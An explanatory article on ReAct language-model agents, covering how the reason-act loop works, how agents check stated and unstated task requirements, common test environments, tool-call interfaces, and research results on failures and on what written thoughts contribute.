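# ReAct agents and how they check the requirements of a task

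## Language-model agents and the two kinds of requirement

ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting", is a method for running a large language model as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps instead of answering in one go. The model writes a short note about what to do next, issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it ends the task. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022). Researchers still build on it. Liu, Kang and colleagues added a new control system around a ReAct agent in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (2026) and used plain ReAct as one of their baselines.

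Most tasks come with conditions, such as a price limit, a deadline or a list of things to leave alone. The text of the task stays in a ReAct agent's context throughout, so the agent can check what it finds against the written conditions, even if it has never attempted such a task before. It has much less information to work from when a condition matters but nobody wrote it down.

### Models, prompts and examples

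A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, use as their definition:

p(W) = p(w₀) · p(w₁ | w₀) · p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) · …

Software produces text by picking a likely next token, appending it to the text and running the model again. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it.

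The prompt is the text that the model starts from. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses its next step: the instructions, any examples, and the record of what has happened so far. The information a model can use in a task comes either from its weights, which hold general knowledge from training, or from its context. A user's budget is not in the weights, so if it is not in the context either, the model can only guess at it.

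Examples in the prompt can replace further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They called a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one worked example, and few-shot if it adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. The weights stay the same in all three cases, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training, usually on thousands of examples of the task. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples in its prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

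The original ReAct agents were given one to six examples, each a trajectory (the full record of one attempt at a task) that a person had written by hand. So it is not quite true that ReAct needs no experience of a task. In the household game that Yao and colleagues used, the examples came from the same type of task as the test, though from different instances of it. Later sections use "experience" to mean records of earlier attempts, or lessons drawn from them, that an agent can use in a new task, rather than these handwritten examples.

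### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is a program that the model can operate through text, such as a search engine, the buttons of a web shop or a bank's payment service. Ordinary software, which developers call a harness, connects the model to its tools. It recognises commands in the model's output, runs them, and adds the results to the model's context. The model and its harness make up the agent.

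An agent's environment is whatever it works in, such as a website, a simulated kitchen or a set of apps. An action is a command or tool call that the environment executes, and an observation is what the environment returns afterward. A thought is text that the model writes for itself, which changes its context but not the environment. A ReAct loop is a cycle of thoughts, actions and observations that runs until the model ends the task. An Act-only agent runs the same loop without the thoughts.

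### What came before ReAct

In *ReAct*, a Google Research blog post with the same title as the paper, Yao and Cao (2022) sort the earlier work into methods that prompt a model to reason and methods that prompt it to act.

The best-known method for reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, filled the prompt with examples that spell out the intermediate steps before the answer. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. When the example in the prompt gave only a question and its answer, the model replied 27. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. But chain-of-thought prompting involves no tools, so if the model starts from a false fact, nothing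 from outside corrects the later steps.

The agents of the time had the opposite limitation. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. While browsing, the model had to choose from a short list of commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop. Any other text counted as an invalid action, so the model could not write notes. Each step also began with a fresh context, and the model's only record of earlier steps was a written summary. The model could not use the browser without training, so the researchers collected about 6,000 human demonstrations.

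SayCan, the robot system of Ahn and colleagues, restricted the model even more. The robot had a fixed repertoire of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table, and the language model did not write a plan in its own words. It scored the description of each skill as a possible next step. A separately trained component estimated whether the skill would succeed from where the robot was, and the system multiplied the two numbers:

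score of a skill = p(useful next step, given the instruction) × p(success, given the current state)

Picking up an apple therefore scored low when no apple was in view. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the system added the skill's name to the text, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest. Only the second factor reflected the current state of the room. The language model received no report of whether the last skill had worked.

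In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), success detectors, object recognisers and sometimes a person provided text descriptions of the situation, which the system inserted into the model's prompt. The model could then retry a failed grasp, change its plan or ask a question.

This comes close to ReAct, and Yao and colleagues say that they build on it. They argue, though, that the "monologue" amounts to observations of the environment and a list of what remains to be done, without real reasoning in between. That seems right for most of the system, but one variant, for rearranging blocks on a table, did add chain-of-thought text to keep track of subgoals. ReAct went further by letting the model write thoughts for any purpose between actions and keeping them in the context for later steps.

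### Stated and unstated requirements

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return train to Vienna and a hotel for the two nights of a conference, 14 to 16 May, for less than €500 in total.

A stated requirement is a condition, given in the prompt, on the result of a task or how it is carried out. The destination, the dates, the two nights and the price limit are all stated. To check the price limit, the agent needs only the prompt and the prices on the screen. If the train costs €180 and the hotel €290, the total is €470 and the booking is within the limit.

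Unstated requirements also determine whether someone did the task well, but they are not in the prompt. They come in two sorts, which an agent discovers in very different ways.

Some belong to the environment. The booking site may accept payment only from customers who have signed in. The user did not mention this and may not have thought of it. An agent that tries to pay without signing in gets an error message. This is a hidden precondition: something that must be true before an action can work. Liu and colleagues give a formal version. Let A be an intermediate goal that has to come before another goal, B. Then

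Pr(B holds after the next action) > 0 only if A already holds.

No action can achieve B until A is true. The agent isn't given the intermediate goals or their order, so it has to infer both from the instruction, the history of the attempt and the environment's responses. It can sometimes infer a requirement without failing first. Most people would guess that a booking site requires them to sign in, and a model may have learned this in training. If the guess is missing or wrong, the failed action at least shows that something is wrong.

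An unstated expectation is a requirement of the user that the environment does not enforce. For example, a hotel 40 kilometres outside Vienna may satisfy every word of the request and still be useless to someone who has to be at a conference by nine. The site accepts the booking, and the confirmation looks the same as it would for a hotel next door to the venue. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects cases of this kind. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. A user who asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor does not want the vendor to read the internal comments on pricing. In both cases the environment allows the harmful action, so no error message will prompt the agent to check for the expectation. The agent can often discover it by checking anyway, for instance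 by looking at the backup status before it deletes anything.

The line between stated and unstated requirements is not always sharp. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a simulated online shop, quotes a request for sneakers that are "good in rain weather" and have "puffy soles". The scoring program looks for the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole". Neither phrase is in the request, but anyone who reads it would infer something similar. It seems reasonable to count a requirement as stated when it follows from the wording in this way, though the agent then has to interpret the text before it can check anything. In the Vienna request, two careful readers could disagree about whether "in total" covers the city's tourist tax.

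*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this middle ground. It divides the information in a task into the goal, the context (such as which files or sources to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do. For each type, it includes one version of the task where the information is ambiguous and another where it is missing. In one scheduling task, the ambiguous version forbids using clearly secret material but describes certain profile tools as resources for the job. The version with the missing constraint omits the prohibition. The paper also notes that such information may appear in a tool's description or output, not only in the user's request. So a rule the user left out can still enter the agent's context midway through a task, and the agent can then check it much as it checks a stated requirement.

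### Four test environments

Much of the research on ReAct agents uses the same few simulated environments.

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text-based household game with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it in a certain place. The agent types commands to go somewhere, open a cupboard or pick something up. When a command fails, the game prints only "Nothing happens", so the agent learns that the command failed but not why.

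WebShop contains about 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,000 shopping requests written by people. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and ends the task by buying one item.

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, with data for around 100 invented people. According to *ProST* (2025), the agent writes code that operates the apps through 457 APIs (commands that a program offers to other programs), and a typical task takes about 50 lines. Many tasks involve several apps, and the agent often has to sign in to an app before using it.

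*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets experiments from the elementary-school curriculum in a text world of ten connected locations. In one of its 30 tasks, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, which it can do by wiring the fork into a circuit with a light bulb. The simulated physics creates hidden preconditions. For instance, a solar panel produces power only outdoors.

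The usual measure in these environments is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent met every scored requirement. WebShop also awards partial credit, according to this formula:

score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The request for sneakers has four conditions: two attributes, one option (black and blue) and a price under 90 dollars. A pair that meets all of them except the price scores 3/4 if it is the right type of product, but the purchase still counts as a failure in the success rate. Any product that meets all the conditions earns the full score, even if it is not the one the writer of the request had in mind.

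## How the loop works, step by step

### The formal description

Yao and colleagues describe an agent as a system that takes turns with its environment. At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and then takes an action aₜ from a set A, which contains everything the environment can execute. In a web shop, A consists of searches and clicks. The agent chooses by a policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each action a probability that depends on the context cₜ:

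cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

This is the record of the attempt so far. The formula leaves out the task text and the worked examples, which also stay in the context.

An Act-only agent has to go straight from this record to the next action, which is hard when the right action depends on facts from several earlier observations. ReAct enlarges the set of things that the model may output:

Â = A ∪ L

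Here L is language, meaning any text at all. The next output can now be an action or a thought, and the two change the context differently:

after an action: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

after a thought: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The harness runs actions but not thoughts. If the model writes "I have paid for the hotel" as a thought, no payment takes place, and no observation comes back to confirm or contradict it. But the thought stays in the context, which the policy depends on, so it affects every later choice.

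Yao and colleagues demonstrated this by editing thoughts by hand. In one household task, the agent failed after writing a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. The person did not change the model's weights or choose any of its actions.

Because L has no limits, an agent could hardly learn to use it from scratch by trial and error, so the method needs a model that already writes sensible text. The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

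### The loop as a program

In pseudocode, the whole method is short:

```
context = instructions + examples + task
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output is a thought:
        continue
    if output is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = environment(output)
    context = context + observation
return no answer
```

The loop stops when the model issues the finish action or reaches the step limit. For question answering, Yao and colleagues counted a thought and the action after it as one step. They allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and five on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Raising the limits did not improve results. Only 0.84% of correct attempts on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every step. In one version, an agent that ran out of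 steps switched to chain-of-thought prompting. The model answered the question 21 times without tools, and the software took the most common answer.

Limiting the number of passes also limits token use, since the model rereads the whole context on each pass. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured token use on 164 simulated customer-service tasks in *Prefix Executability*. A ReAct agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used about 86,000 tokens per task on average, and one running on Meta's Llama-4 Maverick used about 374,000. These totals count early text again each time the model rereads it.

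The program doesn't test whether the answer is right. The model decides when to finish, so any check on the result has to happen in its thoughts or in extra software around the loop.

### One question from start to finish

For the Wikipedia tasks, the agent had three actions:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name. If there is no such page, it suggests five similar names.
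- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the task.

Yao and colleagues deliberately made these tools weaker than the best existing search software because they wanted the model to find information by reasoning.

One of the six examples in the ReAct paper's HotpotQA prompt is about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The question is how high the land is in the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The table paraphrases this handwritten example.

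| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area that the eastern sector reaches, then find its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | A description of the orogeny that does not mention an eastern sector |
| 2 | The eastern sector is missing, so look it up | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
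| 4 | Search for the region in the United States instead | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This is the range that the question asks for | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The term "High Plains" isn't in the question, so nobody could have written the third search before step 2 returned its result. A fixed plan would not have allowed for the ambiguous result in step 3, which the thought in step 4 resolves using general knowledge about where Colorado is. By step 5 the context contains both the question and the figures, so the model can compare them. An agent in a web shop can compare a product with a request in the same way.

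### Thoughts at every step or only at some

In the Wikipedia examples, a thought comes before every action. Yao and colleagues call these dense thoughts. They used sparse thoughts for ALFWorld and WebShop, where an attempt can involve many actions. Some ALFWorld tasks take more than 50, and most of these are routine, such as going to a cupboard, opening it, and going to the next one. The human-written ALFWorld examples use thoughts only to break the goal into parts, note that a part is complete, decide which part comes next, or guess where an object might be.

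After each observation, the model can write either a thought or a command, with no special mechanism for switching between them. The examples make a thought more likely in the kinds of situation where a person wrote one.

Dense thoughts make the agent interpret every result, but they fill the context and take time. Yao and colleagues also found that ReAct made more reasoning errors on HotpotQA than chain-of-thought prompting did, which they attributed to the strict alternation of thoughts and actions. With sparse thoughts, the agent does less work on routine steps but may keep acting when it should stop and reconsider.

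### Structured tool calls

In 2022 the harness had to find the action in ordinary text. It looked for a pattern such as "search[", took the text between the brackets and ran it. Most current agents instead use structured tool calls, also known as function calling.

The developer describes each tool in a schema that lists its name, parameters and parameter types. The software that runs the model inserts these descriptions into the prompt, using a template that follows the format the model learned in training. To act, the model writes a call, typically in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A parser recognises the call and converts it into a record with separate fields for the tool and its arguments. The harness then runs the tool as before. In the formal description, only the notation for the elements of A has changed.

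Since training has already taught the model how to call tools, the prompt often needs no worked trajectories. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) used a few sentences to tell their coding agents to write the function the user describes and, if they liked, check it by calling a tool named run_tests. They also tested a version in the style of the original ReAct, with written thoughts and text actions, whose prompt described the format but included no solved problem. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) built ReAct agents that diagnose failures in computer systems. Their long prompt contained rules and a six-phase procedure but no worked trajectories.

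### Models trained to reason between calls

Yao and colleagues had early evidence that training could replace examples in the prompt. With two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods they compared on HotpotQA, because these models had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct was the best of the four.

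Developers now build this into the model. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax describes a model trained for what it calls interleaved thinking. The model produces reasoning rₜ and then an action aₜ, the tool returns an observation oₜ, and the cycle repeats:

r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …

This is the ReAct loop with dense thoughts, though the model learned the pattern in training. MiniMax keeps all the earlier reasoning in the context. A harness can instead save space by deleting old reasoning before each new call and leaving only the actions and their results, but the agent may then have to work out again why it took those actions. MiniMax compared the two options and found that keeping the reasoning gave better results across its agent benchmarks, with especially large gains in software engineering and in searches that take many steps.

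A model that reasons well does not automatically use tools well. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) studies Alibaba's Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When given a Python tool for difficult mathematics problems, the models made almost no calls to it in 400 attempts and kept reasoning in text. Offering the tool also lowered their scores. After further training that taught them to mix reasoning with code, models with 4 and 30 billion weights scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

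*DeepTool* (2026) tested how the amount of reasoning between calls affects tool use by varying the number of tokens a model could use for thinking at each step. More thinking made tool use more accurate, but the gains tapered off, sooner on easier tasks. With a very low token limit, the model sometimes did worse than with no thinking at all, especially on hard benchmarks, because its reasoning was shallow or broke off partway.

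### How the interface changes behaviour

A structured call passes through several pieces of software before the tool runs. If one of them fails to recognise the call, the harness may receive an empty list of calls and no error message, as if the model had decided not to use a tool. Wang and Sang studied how often this happens and what effect it has.

Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for programming, on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. With the template and parser that the documentation recommends for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0.00 on simple calls. With a template and parser made for this particular model, it scored 0.96. When only one of the two was replaced, the software still recognised none of the 200 first responses, compared with 196 when both were replaced. The model had mostly been making correct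 calls, since 92 of 100 responses that had scored zero passed the official check when they used a different program to extract the calls.

This mismatch can also distort comparisons between models. On a set of 100 programming problems, the mismatched parser detected no calls at any model size. A separate search of the raw text found 0 apparent calls from the smallest model, 21 from the one with 7 billion weights and 80 from the one with 32 billion. The parser's output alone would have suggested that larger models tried to use the tool no more often than smaller ones.

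Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem. Its only tool was run_tests, but in 23 of the 100 problems it tried to call the function it was supposed to write, such as check_password_strength. A fuller description of the tool hardly helped (22 wrong calls), and telling the model to write a thought before making a call raised the number to 59. A strict schema eliminated the wrong calls by preventing the model from generating any call that broke the schema's rules. With the rest of the setup unchanged, the schema raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

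So the same model can look incapable of using a tool, or confused about it, because of software that the user never sees. It is less clear whether structured calls are better or worse than the text format of the original ReAct. In the tests by Wang and Sang, the text version did better with both models for which they had a fair comparison:

| Model | Solved with text ReAct | Solved with structured calls |
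|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

On the 96 problems where the software could read Llama's calls in both versions, the text version solved 78 and the structured version 60, so unread calls do not explain the Llama result. However, Wang and Sang made 27 comparisons in this part of their work and corrected for the risk of chance findings. Neither difference passes the corrected threshold, though Llama's comes very close (p = 0.0019, against a threshold of 0.00185). Both models are small by current standards, and the test involved one kind of task and one tool. The result is a reason not to assume that the newer format always helps, but it provides little evidence about the largest models.

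Executing more tool calls also doesn't guarantee that an agent will solve more tasks. In τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, the matching template and parser raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636 over 115 shop tasks. The number of tasks solved rose from 7 to 10, which could easily be chance.

### Repeated calls and abandoned plans

The loop can fail even when the interface works. Yao and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the model sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the cycle. They suspected this happened because their decoding method always picked the most probable next token. The structure of the loop may also contribute. A failed call often adds little to the context except an error message, so the model chooses its next action from nearly the same context, with one more copy of the failed call to imitate.

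Jha and colleagues found the same behaviour in much newer models. Their agents used recorded logs, measurements and alerts to look for the causes of simulated failures in cloud software. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 12% of tool calls repeated an earlier call. The vast majority of repeats were failed calls that the agent ran again without correcting them. Jha and colleagues found no case where fetching the same data twice helped, although it can be useful, for instance to re-examine the data in light of a new theory.

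Repetition wastes steps and context, but it does not seem to decide whether an attempt succeeds. Jha and colleagues used a published scheme for classifying agent failures and found repeated steps in more than half of the successful attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Flash and more than half of its failed ones. Incorrect verification, where the agent checks its work and wrongly approves it, was a much better predictor of failure. It occurred in 66% of the model's failed attempts and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that gap comes from the definition, since approving a wrong answer is itself a verification error.

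OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also abandoned their stated plans more than half the time. One attraction of ReAct is that agents can change their plans, which is often sensible. But Jha and colleagues describe agents that abandoned plans because they lost track of early steps as the context grew, or because they decided too soon that they had found the cause and skipped the remaining checks.

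The order of events matters because the loop only ever adds to the context. An early mistaken conclusion stays there along with the evidence against it, and nothing marks it as out of date. To test this, Jha and colleagues rearranged investigations so that they led from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information. They measured how often an agent got the right diagnosis in most of its repeated runs, and this improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. Jha and colleagues had an interest in finding faults with ReAct, because they use these findings to argue for their own design, in which ordinary code decides what to inspect next and the model only judges the evidence. The rearrangement test is still good evidence, because it changed only the order.

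### Malformed arguments

A call can also fail because the model wrote it incorrectly. Jha and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the failed tool calls in their study failed only because of errors in form, such as an argument of the wrong type or a combination of parameters that the tool does not accept.

Wang and Sang counted format errors in one common case, where a model sends a program to a tool inside a JSON call. The model has to write the program's quotation marks and line breaks as escape codes, or the parser cannot tell where the program ends. They checked the first responses of general-purpose Qwen2.5 models to 100 programming problems. The model with 3 billion weights made this or a similar error in 41 responses, the 7-billion model in 33, and the 32-billion model in 9. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, made such errors in only 6 responses because it rarely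 attempted a call.

Larger models make fewer of these mistakes, and software that restricts what the model can generate, like the strict schema for Llama, can prevent many of the rest. Neither can ensure that a correctly written argument has the right value.

### Invalid steps and recovery

An agent can make an invalid call, notice the error and still finish the task. Rezaeian and colleagues describe a user who wants to remove a contact from a phone. The agent tries to delete the contact using the phone number, but the tool rejects the call because it expects an internal identifier. The agent then searches for the number, gets the identifier and deletes the contact. A test that checks only the final state of the phone gives this attempt the same score as one without any mistake.

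To separate the two, they check every call in a trajectory. A call is executable if the tool exists, its arguments fit the schema, the values it refers to are available and its preconditions hold. The first-error depth is the position of the first call that fails this check. If an attempt contains T calls and all of them are executable, its first-error depth is T + 1. The overall success rate then splits into two parts:

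P(success) = q · s + (1 − q) · r

Here q is the share of attempts with no invalid call, s is the success rate among those attempts, and r, the recovery rate, is the success rate among attempts with at least one invalid call.

Rezaeian and colleagues ran a plain ReAct agent with GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from BFCL, with a limit of ten actions. The agent made an invalid call in 61 tasks and completed none of them. On 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone and its apps, it made an invalid call in 52 and recovered in 27% of those. With Llama-4 Maverick, the agent made invalid calls in 126 BFCL tasks and 101 ToolSandbox tasks.

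The recovery rate on BFCL can be much higher when the model writes a plan first and receives it as guidance while it works. With GPT-5.4, this planning agent made invalid calls in more tasks than plain ReAct did, 106 of 200, but it recovered in 88% of those tasks and completed 94% of all tasks, compared with 61% for plain ReAct. The plan may have helped the model see what remained to be done after an error, but the experiment did not isolate the reason. With Llama-4 Maverick, 138 of the planning agent's 148 successes came after an invalid call. Such calls may be harmless when the tool simply rejects them, but the final score doesn't show how often this happened.

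The formula also gives s, the success rate on attempts where the environment accepted every call. For the plain ReAct agent with GPT-5.4, s is about 88% on BFCL and 70% on ToolSandbox. Failures without a rejected call were even more common in the customer-service tasks, where the agent had to follow an airline's or a shop's policies. It completed just 43% of the 164 tasks, although it made an invalid call in only 9. Of its more than 90 failures, 7 involved a rejected call.

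## What the written thoughts contribute

Yao and colleagues argued that language models do better when they alternate between reasoning and acting than when they do only one. Comparing ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting measures what the actions add, and comparing it with an Act-only agent measures what the thoughts add. Neither comparison shows whether writing thoughts between actions works better than writing a plan at the start.

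### Questions and claims

In 2022, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B in several ways to answer HotpotQA questions and judge FEVER claims. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
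| ReAct, then chain of thought if it ran out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Chain of thought, then ReAct if the 21 answers disagreed | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to the Act-only method raised its score by about two percentage points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Adding actions to thoughts had mixed results. ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail, but 2 points lower on HotpotQA. Other researchers' systems, trained for these benchmarks, scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER, far above every prompting method.

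To see where ReAct and chain-of-thought went wrong, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts by each. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating a step, made up 47% of the ReAct failures and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. Another 23% of the ReAct failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. In the remaining failures, the answer was right but didn't match the official wording. The two methods failed on nearly the same share of questions, so these percentages are comparable, though samples of 50 give only rough figures.

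Looking things up prevented one kind of error but introduced others, which explains why combining the methods worked best. The combined versions also needed only 3 to 5 chain-of-thought answers to match the accuracy of a vote among 21.

### Household games

Thoughts made a much bigger difference in ALFWorld. For each of the six task types, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories with thoughts. They made six prompts from these, each containing two of the three in a different order. The Act-only agent got the same trajectories without the thoughts. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of 134 games, and the best Act-only prompt in 45%. BUTLER, an older agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type, succeeded in 37%.

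Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best Act-only prompt. But changing the choice or order of the examples could shift the ReAct result by 23 points, almost as much as removing the thoughts did.

Without thoughts, the agent often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what had happened. In one game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

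Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered by rewriting them in the style of *Inner Monologue*, to cover only the state of the environment and what the agent still had to do. With the best prompt of this kind, the agent succeeded in 53% of games, compared with 71% for ReAct. These agents often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal, and they struggled to guess where an object might be. The most useful thoughts were apparently those that divided up the goal or applied common sense about where people keep things.

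On HotpotQA, the PaLM model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model after it was fine-tuned on ReAct trajectories. The 62-billion model, fine-tuned the same way, beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on Act-only trajectories also worked much better than fine-tuning on chains of thought or plain answers. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to look things up, and the thoughts added to it.

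### Moving, emptying and mismatching the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for the ALFWorld results at all. They kept the games and the rest of the ReAct setup, and changed only the worked examples in the prompt:

- **Thoughts first:** all the thoughts in an example become one plan before the first action, without details that the agent could not yet know.
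- **Placebo:** a stock phrase replaces the thoughts, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."
- **Failures:** the example shows two invalid commands and the game's response, "Nothing happens", instead of advice on what to do next.
- **Other task:** both examples come from a different type of task, such as cooling an object when the agent has to clean one.

The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added Act-only agents. The table shows the success rates it reports, in percent.

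| Model | Act-only | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo | Failures | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games per condition. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 because of the cost, so a success rate near 50% for either model has a margin of error of about 13 points.

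Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the position of the thoughts nor their content explains how well ReAct works. The evidence on position is fairly strong for ALFWorld. All three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts at the front, by 11 to 19 points, while Claude won four fewer games out of 60, which could be chance. These agents still wrote a plan, so the result is evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions, not against reasoning in general. Planning ahead is also easy in ALFWorld because, as Bhambri and colleagues point out, the household does not change on its own, so events cannot make the plan out of date.

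The conclusion about the content of the thoughts is weaker. Claude completed 34 of 60 games with ordinary ReAct and 18 with placebo thoughts, a drop that would rarely occur by chance. It also did worse with the placebo than with no thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues mention this decline but keep their general conclusion. GPT-3.5 Instruct also lost almost 10 points with the placebo. Claude and GPT-3.5 Instruct were the only models that did better with ReAct than with Act-only prompting. The simplest reading is that the content mattered for the two models that benefited from thoughts, while the other two had little benefit to lose.

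GPT-4's success rate was 70% without written thoughts and 26.7% with them, which is the best evidence that thoughts can do harm. One published ReAct trajectory suggests how this can happen. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. After finding the pencil, it wrote that the first shelf was empty and that it therefore needed a different one. The next shelf held a mug, so it wrote that it needed an empty shelf. It never completed the task. A reasonable thought also did not guarantee a usable command, as GPT-3.5 Instruct's next action after writing a thought was invalid 40% of the time.

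Using examples from a different task had by far the largest effect, leaving every model below 7%. Smaller mismatches also hurt some models. When Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, while Claude fell only from 56.6% to 50%. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object but the task was to put away two. Claude still scored 60% when one of its two examples came from a different task.

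These results cast serious doubt on the idea that the models learned a general way of working from a few examples. They are weaker evidence about the thoughts in particular. With the thoughts at the front, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score also fell, from 46.6% to 10.4%, when both examples came from another task. The models seem to have copied the sequence of steps in the examples whether or not the thoughts and actions alternated.

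Some of the newer models failed because of how they formatted their output. GPT-4o, for example, scored zero in every version of ALFWorld, including Act-only, because it put explanations before its commands and the software could not read them. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with ReAct, it succeeded in 85% of ALFWorld games. In their tests, agents without thoughts did worse than ReAct on every model and benchmark. Bhambri and colleagues report only single-digit success rates on WebShop, which are too low to be much evidence of what the thoughts contribute.

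### Reasoning when the situation changes

Newer models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can switch a single model's reasoning on and off. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this in a task where a plan can go out of date. The agent has to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. It sees which files are locked at the start and has up to eight turns. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on a random file. The agent gets a notice that identifies the file but not its new state, so it has to work that out from the history.

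The main measure is the violation rate:

V = attempts to move or delete a locked file ÷ all such attempts on files still waiting to be archived

Without reasoning, the violation rate was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, both small models. When the models reasoned before every command, the rates were at most 2.3% and 4.8%, respectively. Mouseli and Moayedi then separated the benefit of writing a thought from the benefit of being able to reread it later. Deleting each thought after the command that followed it raised Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only about half a percentage point, so most of the benefit came from reasoning just before each command.

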